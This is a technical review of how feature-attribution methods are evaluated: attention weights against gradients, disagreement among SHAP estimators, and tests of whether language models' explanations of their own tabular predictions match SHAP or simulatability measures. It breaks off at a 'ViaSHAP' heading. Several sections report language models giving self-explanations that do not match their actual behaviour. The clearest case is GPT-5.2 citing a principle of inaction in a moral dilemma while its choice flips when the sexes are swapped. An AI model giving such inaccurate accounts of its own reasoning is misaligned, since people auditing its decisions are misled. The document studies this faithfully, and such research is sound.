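The rule for combining rows matters for numerical features too. For a linear model with all the data as baselines, averaging the signed attributions over the same data gives zero for every feature, so any ranking based on those averages would be sampling noise.

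Even with the right rule, the amount of noise left in the reference depends on the sample count, and the default counts in Captum and the SHAP package differ fortyfold. *Confident Feature Ranking* points out that unstable global importance values can make the ranking unstable. It also finds that a naive bootstrap, which recomputes the ranking on resampled data to get a range of plausible ranks for each feature, gives ranges that fail to cover the true ranks. Repeating the calculation and noting the spread may therefore understate the uncertainty.

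Ucar and Hajiramezanali (2022) note that the feature rankings of neural networks can change with the random seed used to initialise and train them. More samples can't remove this variation. A GradientSHAP reference describes one trained network, so retraining on the same data might produce a different reference. The risk is likely to be greatest for small datasets, and two of IFENet's four datasets have fewer than 800 training rows. Training each network several times, recomputing the reference each time and reporting the spread would show whether one method's lead over another is larger than the differences between seeds.

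## Judging attention weights by agreement with gradient attributions

An attention layer gives each word of a text a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the words' vectors. Because the model already computes these weights for every prediction, researchers often display them as a heatmap and treat the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the prediction.

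In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They argued that faithful weights should rank words much as other importance measures do, and that different weights should lead to a different prediction. Their main model was a BiLSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions and keeps a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. The attention layer then takes a weighted average of the hidden states. For each text, they compared the attention ranking with one based on gradients and one based on leaving out each word in turn.

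The attention and gradient rankings agreed only weakly, with mean Kendall's τ ranging from 0.08 to 0.47 across seven text classification datasets. Attention agreed about as weakly with leave-one-out. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed more with each other than either did with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Jain and Wallace also found that they could often move the attention to other words without changing the output. In one negative film review, they shifted it from "waste" to "was" and the prediction stayed the same.

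"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) warns that gradients and leave-one-out are not "ground truth", and that how strongly attention should correlate with them is subjective. The two methods are also less independent than they look, since both measure the effect of changing one word while the others stay in place.

### Why a simpler model scored higher

Jain and Wallace ran the same comparison on a model without the LSTM, in which each hidden state depends on a single word. The correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. They had expected this, and the formula for the gradient explains it. They computed gradients with the attention weights held fixed. If αₜ is the weight on word t, its reference score in the simple model is

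gₜ = αₜ · rₜ

where rₜ is the strength of the output's response to word t before weighting. The attention weight is a factor of its own reference, as IFENet's importance score was. If the two factors are independent and log-normal, and the logarithms of the weights have twice the spread of the other factor, τ averages 0.70. Arithmetic alone could therefore account for correlations of the size that Jain and Wallace found.

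In the BiLSTM, every hidden state can carry information from every word, so the score becomes a sum over all positions s:

gₜ = |Σₛ αₛ · rₛₜ|

Here rₛₜ is the effect of word t through the hidden state at position s. A word with almost no attention can still score highly if it influences a neighbour's hidden state that gets a lot of attention. The weights apply to hidden states, but the heatmap displays them as if they applied to words. This is a good reason to doubt the heatmap, even if gradients aren't the right ground truth.

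### Higher agreement as evidence of faithfulness

Other researchers later used the same comparison to argue that they had improved attention. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, observed that the hidden states of an LSTM tend to point in similar directions. Attention takes a weighted average of these states, so when they are similar, changing the weights has little effect on the result. They added a training penalty that pushes the hidden states apart, and the correlation between attention and gradients rose on 13 of 14 datasets. It rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp reviews, for example, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

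These are Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves. Mohankumar and colleagues preferred them to Kendall's τ because the order of the many unimportant words adds noise to τ. The size of the improvement depended on which attribution method was the reference. On newsgroup posts, the correlation with plain gradients rose from 0.72 to 0.96, while the correlation with Integrated Gradients rose only from 0.65 to 0.67. On a set of tweets, the correlations rose, but a second measure, the distance between the two sets of scores, got worse.

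The same paper has better evidence, from an experiment that directly tests whether the attended states matter to the model. Mohankumar and colleagues erased hidden states from most to least attended, and the prediction flipped much sooner in the new model than in the ordinary LSTM on several datasets.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) presents two methods for tracing attention weights back to the input words in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers stack many attention layers, and each layer mixes information from different words, so the weights in the last layer no longer refer to individual words. The first method, attention rollout, averages each layer's matrix of attention weights with the identity matrix, which represents the part of each vector that skips the attention step, and multiplies the resulting matrices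 across layers. The second, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each word to the final layer.

On a small transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, the last layer's raw attention had a Spearman correlation of 0.29 with scores from blanking out words. Rollout reached 0.71 and flow 0.70, but raw attention in the first layer had already reached 0.69. On DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, all three methods had correlations with gradients of between 0.09 and 0.14 in the last layer. Abnar and Zuidema described rollout and flow as slightly better there, but correlations this low give little support to any of the three. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, a 2020 paper on a competing method, notes that Abnar and Zuidema used no benchmark whose relevance scores were independent of the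 network.

### How well the reference methods agree with each other

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) asked whether attribution methods agree with each other well enough to serve as a standard for attention. They used a BiLSTM and DistilBERT on five datasets. The task in SST-2 and IMDb is to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The other three datasets contain sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other (MNLI and SNLI) or whether two questions are duplicates (Quora).

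They trained each model three times per dataset with different random seeds and explained 500 test examples for each trained copy. The five attribution methods were Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP and LIME, which masks random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For attention, they used the BiLSTM's raw weights and DistilBERT's rollout scores. The table gives the range of mean Kendall's τ across datasets.

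| Pair of methods | DistilBERT, all five datasets | BiLSTM, sentiment | BiLSTM, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP | 0.39 to 0.55 | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.86 to 0.87 | 0.58 to 0.62 |
| GradientSHAP and Deep SHAP | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.70 to 0.81 | 0.22 to 0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 to 0.22 | 0.73 to 0.87 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
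| LIME and GradientSHAP | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.20 to 0.32 |
| Attention and GradientSHAP | 0.05 to 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.02 to 0.25 |

On DistilBERT, only methods that share a calculation agree even moderately. GradientSHAP is a variant of Integrated Gradients, and Deep SHAP is DeepLIFT averaged over several baselines, according to Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*. GradientSHAP and Deep SHAP are both supposed to estimate SHAP values, but they hardly agree.

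Neely and colleagues found this surprising because they regarded the two methods as versions of one algorithm. It is less surprising given that the methods handle nonlinear functions differently. GradientSHAP uses ordinary gradients, while Deep SHAP uses DeepLIFT's rule, which replaces the gradient with the function's overall slope between baseline and input.

Suppose f = s(x₁) + 0.5·x₂, where s rises from 0 to 1 as x₁ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At the input (2, 1) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0.5. DeepLIFT also gives x₁ a score of 1, because it multiplies the slope of s between the baseline and the input, (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 0.5, by the change in x₁, which is 2. But Captum applies this rule only to a small set of nonlinear functions. If s is not among them, Captum uses the ordinary gradient, which is zero at this input, so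 x₁ gets a score of 0 and ranks below x₂. DistilBERT contains many operations that don't fit the rule neatly, such as multiplying vectors by attention weights that depend on the input. These operations are a likely source of the gap, though Neely and colleagues did not test this.

Correlations are only moderate even within each family of methods. Deep SHAP would reproduce DeepLIFT exactly if both used the same single baseline, so their disagreement presumably comes from the baselines. For GradientSHAP, random sampling adds to the disagreement, especially if Neely and colleagues, who do not report the number of samples, kept Captum's default of five. A new method that reproduced their Integrated Gradients scores exactly would have reached a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.55 with GradientSHAP on DistilBERT, so no one should expect attention to come close to 1.

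On the BiLSTM, by contrast, even methods from different families agree strongly for sentiment, probably because the model comes close to adding up positive and negative words, and attribution methods tend to agree on additive models. Agreement drops for sentence pairs, where the BiLSTM's last stage multiplies and subtracts the two sentences' vectors, so the effect of a word depends on words in the other sentence. High agreement among the five methods may therefore have more to do with the model being easy to explain than with the methods being good.

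Attention still agrees poorly with the other methods on the BiLSTM's sentiment tasks, even though those methods agree with one another. This is the study's best evidence that attention ranks words by something other than what those methods measure. But part of the gap may come from the signs of the scores. Attention weights are never negative, while attributions can be, and the paper does not specify whether the ranking used absolute values. If it used signed values, a word that counts strongly against the prediction would rank last by GradientSHAP and could rank first by attention. Jain and Wallace used absolute values and found correlations of about 0.4 on SST and IMDb with a similar BiLSTM, compared with 0.11 and 0.22 in this study.

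### The choice of reference can reverse the result

A researcher could compare how well four methods explain DistilBERT on SST-2 by scoring each on its agreement with a SHAP method. Based on Neely and colleagues' figures, the researcher would reach opposite conclusions about which is best depending on which SHAP method is the reference.

| Method | τ with GradientSHAP | τ with Deep SHAP |
|---|---|---|
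| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Attention rollout | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The order of the methods reverses completely between the two references. Some of the gaps are small, but Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT swap first and last place by wide margins. Attention rollout and LIME also swap places. On all five datasets, rollout agrees with Deep SHAP better than GradientSHAP does, so anyone who treated Deep SHAP as ground truth would have to conclude that attention is more faithful than GradientSHAP.

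A theoretical link to Shapley values is not enough to decide which method to use as the reference. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued in 2021 that attention flow also produces Shapley values. But in the longer version of *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), attention flow's correlation with GradientSHAP on DistilBERT is only 0.02 to 0.12. The two results are compatible because attention flow's Shapley values divide the flow through the attention weights, not the model's output.

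### Is there one correct ranking?

Neely and colleagues concluded from these results that researchers should stop using agreement to evaluate attention. They argued, among other things, that rank correlation can miss obvious similarities. For the review "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", most methods highlighted roughly the same words, but the average τ across methods was 0.01.

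Noise among unimportant words can lower τ. If two methods agree on the top two words of a 100-word text and order the rest at random, τ averages 0.04. But the example has only about 15 tokens (words, punctuation marks and special markers), and the same agreement there would give an average of 0.26, so the methods must have differed on more than the unimportant words. Using another measure doesn't help either, since Neely and colleagues got similar results with Spearman and Pearson correlations.

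Their deeper objection is that agreement works as a test only if there is a single ideal ranking. A ranking of words may capture just a narrow part of what a model does, and several rankings could be faithful. For instance, when two words contradict each other across a pair of sentences, it is unclear which matters more.

This is right as long as "importance" is undefined. Once someone specifies the question, such as how much the probability of "positive" falls when a padding token replaces a given word, each word has one correct score. Methods that define importance differently may still disagree without either being wrong, but if two methods estimate the same quantity and their rankings are nearly uncorrelated, at most one can be close to right. Neely and colleagues' results are consistent with both cases, so the correlations alone can't identify a faulty method.

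Instead of agreement, they recommend trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly along with diagnostic tests. Human judgment measures plausibility, so it can reject a faithful explanation. On Yelp reviews, Mohankumar and colleagues' ordinary LSTM gave 28.6 percent of its attention to punctuation, which made up 11 percent of the tokens. A hidden state at a full stop can hold a summary of the whole sentence, and if the model uses that summary, the weight on the full stop is faithful, even though a person would call it a bad explanation. Annotators who compared heatmaps preferred the new model's in 72 percent of the Yelp examples, but their preference is weak evidence of whether either heatmap was accurate.

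Agreement with other methods doesn't ensure that people find attention useful. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks on which attention correlates well with feature importance, and studied whether showing people attention weights increased their trust in the model and reliance on it. They concluded that attention was still unsuitable as an explanation. But trust and reliance don't measure faithfulness, since an accurate explanation of a bad model ought to reduce both.

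### Replies from defenders of attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) wrote the best-known reply to Jain and Wallace, *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but criticized the experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text. It is easy to find other weights that give the same result this way, because an average IMDb review has 179 words and the output is a single number. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's view, attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so the existence of alternatives does not refute it.

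They also checked whether the models needed attention. With equal weights on every word, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on a task of detecting diabetes in hospital records. Equal weights also made little difference to Neely and colleagues' BiLSTM, lowering its accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset. Low agreement in models that barely use attention is weak evidence about attention in models that depend on it.

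Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On IMDb, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.863 with equal weights. It did better with the LSTM's weights than with its own on all four datasets. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't establish that they are faithful, because the test measures how useful the weights are to another network, and the LSTM itself may not rely on the same words.

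Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained new networks to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words, with varying success. They took this as a warning against treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. Even this result doesn't prove the original weights unfaithful, since two networks can reach the same predictions in different ways, and each set of weights could correctly describe its own network.

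Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided the problem of choosing a reference method by changing the attention weights of trained classifiers and recording how the predictions changed. Larger weights tended to have larger effects, but there were many exceptions, and ranking by gradient often predicted the effects better than ranking by weight. These results support Jain and Wallace's doubts about attention more directly than their correlations do. They also give some support for using gradients to measure importance, at least for these classifiers.

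### Evidence from current language models

Recent work on larger models covers parts of this dispute but does not repeat Neely and colleagues' full comparison. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines whether one language model's attributions carry over to another. Attention scores agreed strongly across models, but scores from removing parts of the input diverged, so two models can have similar attention patterns and still depend on different words. The attention scores also depended heavily on how the weights were combined. Average and maximum attention gave fairly similar scores, with a squared correlation of 0.67 to 0.96, but rollout had a squared correlation of at most 0.054 with either. Neely and colleagues' rollout results on DistilBERT may therefore not apply to other ways of computing scores from a transformer's attention.

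Some newer methods would be especially hard to judge by agreement with GradientSHAP. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, a method for models that generate text, which scores each token by combining gradients with attention. The comparison would favour Grad-ELLM over pure attention simply because it also uses gradients.

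Gradients are also not always more faithful than attention. *ICE* (2026) scores both by intervention, on seven language models and in six languages. For French text on LFM2, gradients scored 73.4 percent and attention 59.6 percent. For German text on Qwen, attention scored slightly higher, at 82.7 percent to 80.4 percent. In a case like the German one, using gradients as the reference would lower attention's score for differing from a ranking that is no more faithful than its own.

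## Checking language models' explanations of themselves against SHAP

A language model can predict whether a borrower will repay a loan and also explain which facts in the application mattered. A loan officer or a regulator can read the explanation, but it may be convincing even if the model reached its prediction in some other way. To find out how faithful such explanations are, researchers have compared them with SHAP values for the same model.

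One research group compared language models' explanations of themselves with SHAP twice in 2025, both times using financial tables. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, October 2025) studied three models on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, December 2025) tested four models on predicting the bankruptcy of Polish companies, the repayment of loans, and the expiry of financial licences in Hong Kong. All the models were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and none was trained on the tables.

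### SHAP values for a prompt

GradientSHAP doesn't suit this setting because the model writes its numerical prediction as text, which has no gradient with respect to the table's entries. Both studies instead used PermutationExplainer, a SHAP estimator that needs only inputs and outputs. Each prompt listed the names and values of one row's features and asked for a probability, such as the probability that the borrower would repay in full.

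The estimator starts with a prompt whose entries all come from a background row, which serves as the baseline. It switches the entries to the applicant's values one at a time, in random order, and the model makes a new prediction after each switch. Averaging the changes in prediction for each entry over several orders and background rows estimates that entry's Shapley value directly, without using GradientSHAP's straight path from baseline to input.

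Computing the SHAP values takes many predictions. Both studies explained 250 rows per dataset, using four random orders and five background rows, each the average of a group of similar rows. The December study reports about 110,000 predictions for each model on each dataset, or 1.32 million in all.

### How often the models got the direction right

In the December study, AlMarri and colleagues used a separate prompt to give each model the name of one feature and ask whether its impact on the classification task would be positive, neutral or negative. To derive the same kind of label from SHAP, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values over the 250 rows. A correlation above 0.1 counted as positive, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything between as neutral. They used only numerical features.

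The table shows how often the two answers matched when the prompt also asked for a short explanation.

| Model | Bankruptcy (20 features) | Loan repayment (12) | Licence expiry (15) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 65% | 67% | 40% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30% | 58% | 53% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 58% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30% | 25% | 33% | 29% |

Without the request for an explanation, the averages were 50, 46, 29 and 25 percent, in the same order. Only Gemma averaged more than half, and mismatches were common even among the three features with the largest SHAP values.

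AlMarri and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 33 percent, based on three possible answers, but that may be too low. If SHAP rarely gives "neutral", a model that guessed randomly between "positive" and "negative" would be right almost half the time, and Gemma's 27 matches out of 47 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

In the October study, AlMarri and colleagues asked their models a similar question, but they examined only two features and gave no overall score. According to all three models' answers, a higher ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely. This matched the SHAP values for two of the models, but Gemma's SHAP values rose at high ratios. For the loan's sub-grade, a finely divided credit rating, the answers matched the SHAP values for all three. Two hand-picked features are too few to show that five matches out of six is better than the December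 result.

### What the question asked

Some of the mismatches in December may come from the question. The model was asked about the feature's impact on the task before it had seen any rows. Like IFENet's "true importance", "impact" could mean importance in the world, while SHAP describes only the model's predictions. A model could answer correctly that indebted companies go bankrupt more often, even if it didn't use debt in its own predictions.

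The word "positive" is also ambiguous. In the bankruptcy data, the positive class is bankruptcy. A model might label the impact of high profits positive because profits are good for a company, whereas SHAP's direction would be negative because they lower the predicted probability of bankruptcy. The prompt did name the positive class, but small models could easily use "positive" to mean "good" anyway. Across all four models, the answers matched SHAP for 52 percent of features on loan repayment, the only task whose positive class is a good outcome, and for 36 and 40 percent on the other two. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this only hints that the ambiguity affected the answers.

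The "neutral" label has a similar problem. If a model's output rises by a millionth for each extra dollar of revolving balance, the correlation between the balance and its SHAP values is 1. The rule therefore labels the feature positive, though most people would call it neutral. Conversely, a feature that raises the output at both extremes and lowers it in the middle can have large SHAP values and a correlation near zero.

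AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models answered from associations with words in the feature names, such as "profit" or "cash", and suggest replacing the names with neutral labels. But a model given only a name and a task description has little else to answer from, and neutral labels in the question would leave it with no basis for an answer.

It would be fairer to ask a model about a prediction it has just made. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, did this with newer models, including GPT-5-mini. Each model chose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. The reference was a logistic regression fitted to the model's earlier choices. It correctly predicted 80 percent of new choices, and in 61 percent of cases the attribute it identified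 as decisive was the one the model had named.

The rate ranged from 37 percent on software choices for GPT-5-nano to 85 percent on policy choices for GPT-5-mini with reasoning. Better wording therefore doesn't remove the mismatch. The regression is a rough reference, though, because it assumes that each attribute has a fixed weight, and it failed to predict a fifth of the choices.

### Agreement with LightGBM

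Both financial studies also compared the language models with LightGBM, which builds decision trees much as XGBoost does and, unlike the language models, was trained on the data. In the December study, the average Kendall's τ between a language model's SHAP ranking and LightGBM's was 0.04 for bankruptcies, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for licences. The direction of a feature's effect matched for 55 to 60 percent of features, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

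These numbers compare SHAP explanations of two models. The calculation doesn't include any verbal explanations, so the numbers can't be used to judge whether the language models explained themselves faithfully. As with GANDALF and XGBoost, two models can rely on different features, and each ranking can be correct for its own model.

In the October results, for example, the loan's grade ranks first in all three language models and last in LightGBM, among the ten features for which the paper lists importance scores. The grade is just the letter of the sub-grade, so an A1 loan always has grade A. LightGBM ranks the sub-grade first, so the grade adds little to its predictions. Adding the two scores together puts the pair first in all four models. Kendall's τ over the ten features is within 0.05 of zero for every language model, partly because of this duplication.

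The models also differ in substance. A higher interest rate raised the chance of repayment predicted by LightGBM but lowered the chance predicted by all three language models. LightGBM may have learned what the rate adds once the sub-grade is known, while the language models may have followed the general rule that loans with high rates are risky. LightGBM also predicted better. Given one repaid loan and one defaulted loan, it assigned the repaid loan a higher probability of repayment 73 percent of the time, compared with 61 to 67 percent for the language models. An accurate self-explanation from a language model should match that model's own weaker reasoning rather than LightGBM's.

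### What a match would prove

Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP share a formula, which explains much of any agreement between them. A language model's verbal explanation does not share a formula with SHAP. The model writes its explanation one word at a time, while SHAP values are computed from hundreds of predictions on altered inputs. The two are unlikely to be wrong for the same technical reason, so a high rate of agreement between them would be informative.

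They do share one source, the model's general knowledge. A model trained on a lot of text about lending may predict default for indebted borrowers and, when asked, also answer that debt is bad for repayment. That answer would match the SHAP values, but a banker who had never seen the model would give the same answer. One could test for this by comparing Gemma's answers with Llama's SHAP values. If Gemma's answers matched Llama's values as well as they match Gemma's own, the agreement would be no evidence that Gemma can report on its own predictions. Neither study reports this check.

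When a model's explanation disagrees with SHAP, the explanation may be wrong, the question may have been unclear, or the SHAP values may be inaccurate. With only four orders and five background rows, sampling error alone could reverse the measured direction of a weak feature's effect. The October study uses SHAP to audit the explanations, so it assumes the explanation is wrong whenever the two disagree.

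### Applicants who cannot exist

SHAP creates some impossible rows when it replaces entries with those from a background row. For example, a $35,000 loan over 36 months at 6 percent interest has a monthly instalment of about $1,065. If SHAP takes the instalment from a background row, the prompt might describe the same loan with an instalment of $200. The licence data include an employee's longest, average and shortest time in a job, and after the replacement the shortest can be longer than the longest.

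LightGBM applies its thresholds to a row with contradictory entries as it would to any other. A language model reads the feature names along with the numbers, so it may detect the contradiction and, for instance, discount one of the entries or give a cautious probability.

For example, a model might predict a 90 percent chance of repayment for A1 loans and 40 percent for F1 loans, and follow the grade when the grade and sub-grade conflict. If the applicant has an A1 loan and the background row has an F1 loan, switching the grade from F to A raises the prediction from 40 to 90 percent, whether or not the sub-grade has changed. Switching the sub-grade never changes the prediction, so SHAP attributes all 50 percentage points to the grade and none to the sub-grade. But the model may well use the sub-grade to tell A1 loans from A5 loans, and if it names the sub-grade as important, its explanation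 will contradict the SHAP values.

The SHAP values correctly describe how the model responds to these prompts, but half of the prompts describe impossible loans. The model's own explanation of a real prediction is about real loans, so it can differ from the SHAP values even if both are accurate.

Other ways to represent a missing entry also have problems. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) lists three alternatives: using a neutral value such as a long-run average, using an explicit null, or leaving the entry out. A model might read a null as bad news, for example as a sign that the applicant is hiding something.

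In *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, Li, Xu and Li (2025) tested nine language models on 15 tables. They removed one feature at a time from every row and ranked the features by how much accuracy fell. They then compared this ranking with the one each model gave when asked. On a census table for predicting income, the Spearman correlations ranged from −0.54 for Mistral-7B to 0.55 for Gemma-4B.

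The models' stated rankings often matched the statistics of the data more closely than they matched the models' behaviour. On a diabetes dataset, GPT-4.1-mini's ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of each feature's link to the outcome, but −0.10 with the effect of removing the feature. Li and colleagues conclude that language models tend to give plausible explanations that don't match how they act. However, their prompt asked how important each feature was in predicting the outcome, so it was correct for a model to name the strongest predictors.

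Removing features is also a poor reference when they overlap. If a model can get the credit rating from either the grade or the sub-grade, removing just one of them doesn't reduce accuracy, so both look useless.

### CC-SHAP

An older method doesn't need to ask the model about individual features. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, proposed CC-SHAP, which applies SHAP twice: once to the model's answer and once to its written explanation. For each output token, it divides the SHAP value of input token j by the total size of all the values:

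rⱼ = φⱼ / (|φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φ_N|)

Averaging these ratios over the tokens of the explanation gives one list of contributions, and the answer gives another. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and −1 if they are opposite. If two input words contribute 0.8 and 0.2 to the answer but 0.2 and 0.8 to the explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.47.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models on five tasks. For explanations written after the answer, average scores on three of the tasks were between −0.19 and 0.25, so the models generally used the input differently when answering and when explaining. Versions trained for chat mostly scored higher than the base models.

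CC-SHAP measures how much each input word contributes to an explanation, without checking whether what the explanation says is true. If a model writes "I ignored the applicant's age", the word "age" in the input will contribute strongly to that sentence. If age had not affected the answer, CC-SHAP would lower the score even though the explanation is true. CC-SHAP also uses SHAP for both the answer and the explanation, so distortion from masking words can affect both lists of contributions and make them look more alike, or add noise to both and make them look less alike.

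Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and the seven earlier tests they ran alongside it measure only self-consistency (whether a model's outputs fit together), not faithfulness. The earlier tests also disagreed with one another. On one task, the share of a Llama 2 model's explanations that passed ranged from 1 to 65 percent, depending on the test.

### Testing whether explanations predict behaviour

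A good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do next. Researchers can test this property, called simulatability, without SHAP or any other attribution method. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied such a test to 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Each model answered a question about one row of a table, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Mayne and colleagues then took a second row from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted how the first model would answer for the second row, once without its explanation and once with it. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

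NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

An increase from 70 to 80 percent, for example, is a third of the possible improvement, so the NSG is 33 percent.

Across 7,000 pairs of rows from seven datasets, the NSG ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so every model's explanations helped on average. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Because the rows come from real data, the test avoids most of the impossible combinations that SHAP produces.

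The test also found highly misleading explanations, which Mayne and colleagues define as those that lead all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 6 to 15 percent of cases. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men rather than swerve into four women. It cited a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

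Mayne and colleagues ran the kind of control that the financial studies lack. To test whether the explanations contain self-knowledge, they replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell by only 2 to 4 points, for example from 36 to 32 percent for the GPT-5 models. Self-explanations thus have a small but consistent advantage, but another model's explanation of the same answer provides most of their predictive value.

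A low gain doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. *Self-CTRL* (2026) notes that the measure counts only behaviour that an outsider could not already anticipate. An accurate explanation of an obvious decision would score zero.

The predictors may also make little use of the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models simulate text classifiers and found that explanations changed the models' predictions only slightly. The simulators seemed mainly to solve the classification task themselves. When the researchers hid the class names to prevent this, a dummy explanation that revealed the names scored best. Subtracting the accuracy without explanations, as Mayne and colleagues do, stops a predictor's own knowledge from inflating the gain, but doesn't ensure that the predictor makes good use of the explanation.

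Attributions and self-explanations can also be compared by how well they help predict a model's answers, whereas a comparison with SHAP cannot judge between them. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) turned both into text and measured how much each helped GPT-5-mini predict three models' answers to a second question about the same passage. The attributions came from MExGen, which alters parts of the input and records the effect.

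| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most important word or phrase, by attribution | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most important sentence, by attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Attributions can do better or worse than self-explanations, depending on the form of each. The form matters even when the content doesn't change. When another model rewrote MExGen's findings as a fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points. The test therefore measures how useful an explanation is to a particular reader, which is related to faithfulness but not the same.

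### An objection to all such tests

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (July 2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. They say most of these tests, including CC-SHAP, alter the input and observe the output. They object that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, that removing a comma can change its answer, and that unnatural inputs can trigger odd behaviour such as refusals. A model may also answer from stored knowledge instead of the input, they add, for instance by still predicting a sentiment after every emotional word has been removed.

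The point about unnatural inputs applies to the financial studies because they include impossible loans. The point about stored knowledge is weaker. If a model's prediction stays the same whatever the applicant's income, a SHAP value near zero for income is correct, and an explanation that cites income is unfaithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that such a result can be evidence against the explanation.

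In a footnote, they set simulatability aside as a concept rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, but Mayne and colleagues' simulatability test addresses several of their objections. The test uses real rows, and Mayne and colleagues repeated the questions to estimate how much randomness in the answers limits the score. They found that even a perfect predictor of Qwen3-32B's most likely answers would reach an NSG of only 78 percent. The measured value was 36 percent, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. The results also held up under different prompts, though untested wordings could still change them.

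## Scoring Shapley estimates against other Shapley values

Some methods are meant to estimate Shapley values, usually faster than older estimators. The right reference for them is a slower, more exact calculation of the same values, and a large difference from it means the method's estimates are inaccurate. Attention weights and language models' self-explanations can differ from SHAP without being wrong, because they are not estimates of Shapley values.

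### KernelSHAP as the reference

KernelSHAP, one of the estimators that Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the calculation into a regression. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are present. KernelSHAP looks for attributions φᵢ that add up to v(N) − v(∅), the change in output from no features to all of them, and that minimise

Σ ω(S) · (v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ)², with ω(S) = (n − 1) / (C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|))

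The outer sum runs over all subsets except the empty and the full one, and the inner sum runs over the features in S. C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S|. With these weights, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. If there are too many subsets to try, KernelSHAP samples them at random, and its estimates get closer to the Shapley values as the sample grows.

At (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the earlier function x₁·x₂² + 0.2·x₁ outputs 0.2 with only x₁ present, 0 with only x₂, and 1.2 with both. The two single-feature subsets have equal weight, so KernelSHAP minimises (0.2 − φ₁)² + (0 − φ₂)² subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 1.2. The solution is 0.7 and 0.5, which are the Shapley values. GradientSHAP's scores for this function, 0.53 and 0.67, rank the features in the opposite order, so their rank correlation with this reference would be −1. That would be a fair result if the scores were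 meant to estimate the Shapley ranking.

### ViaSHAP

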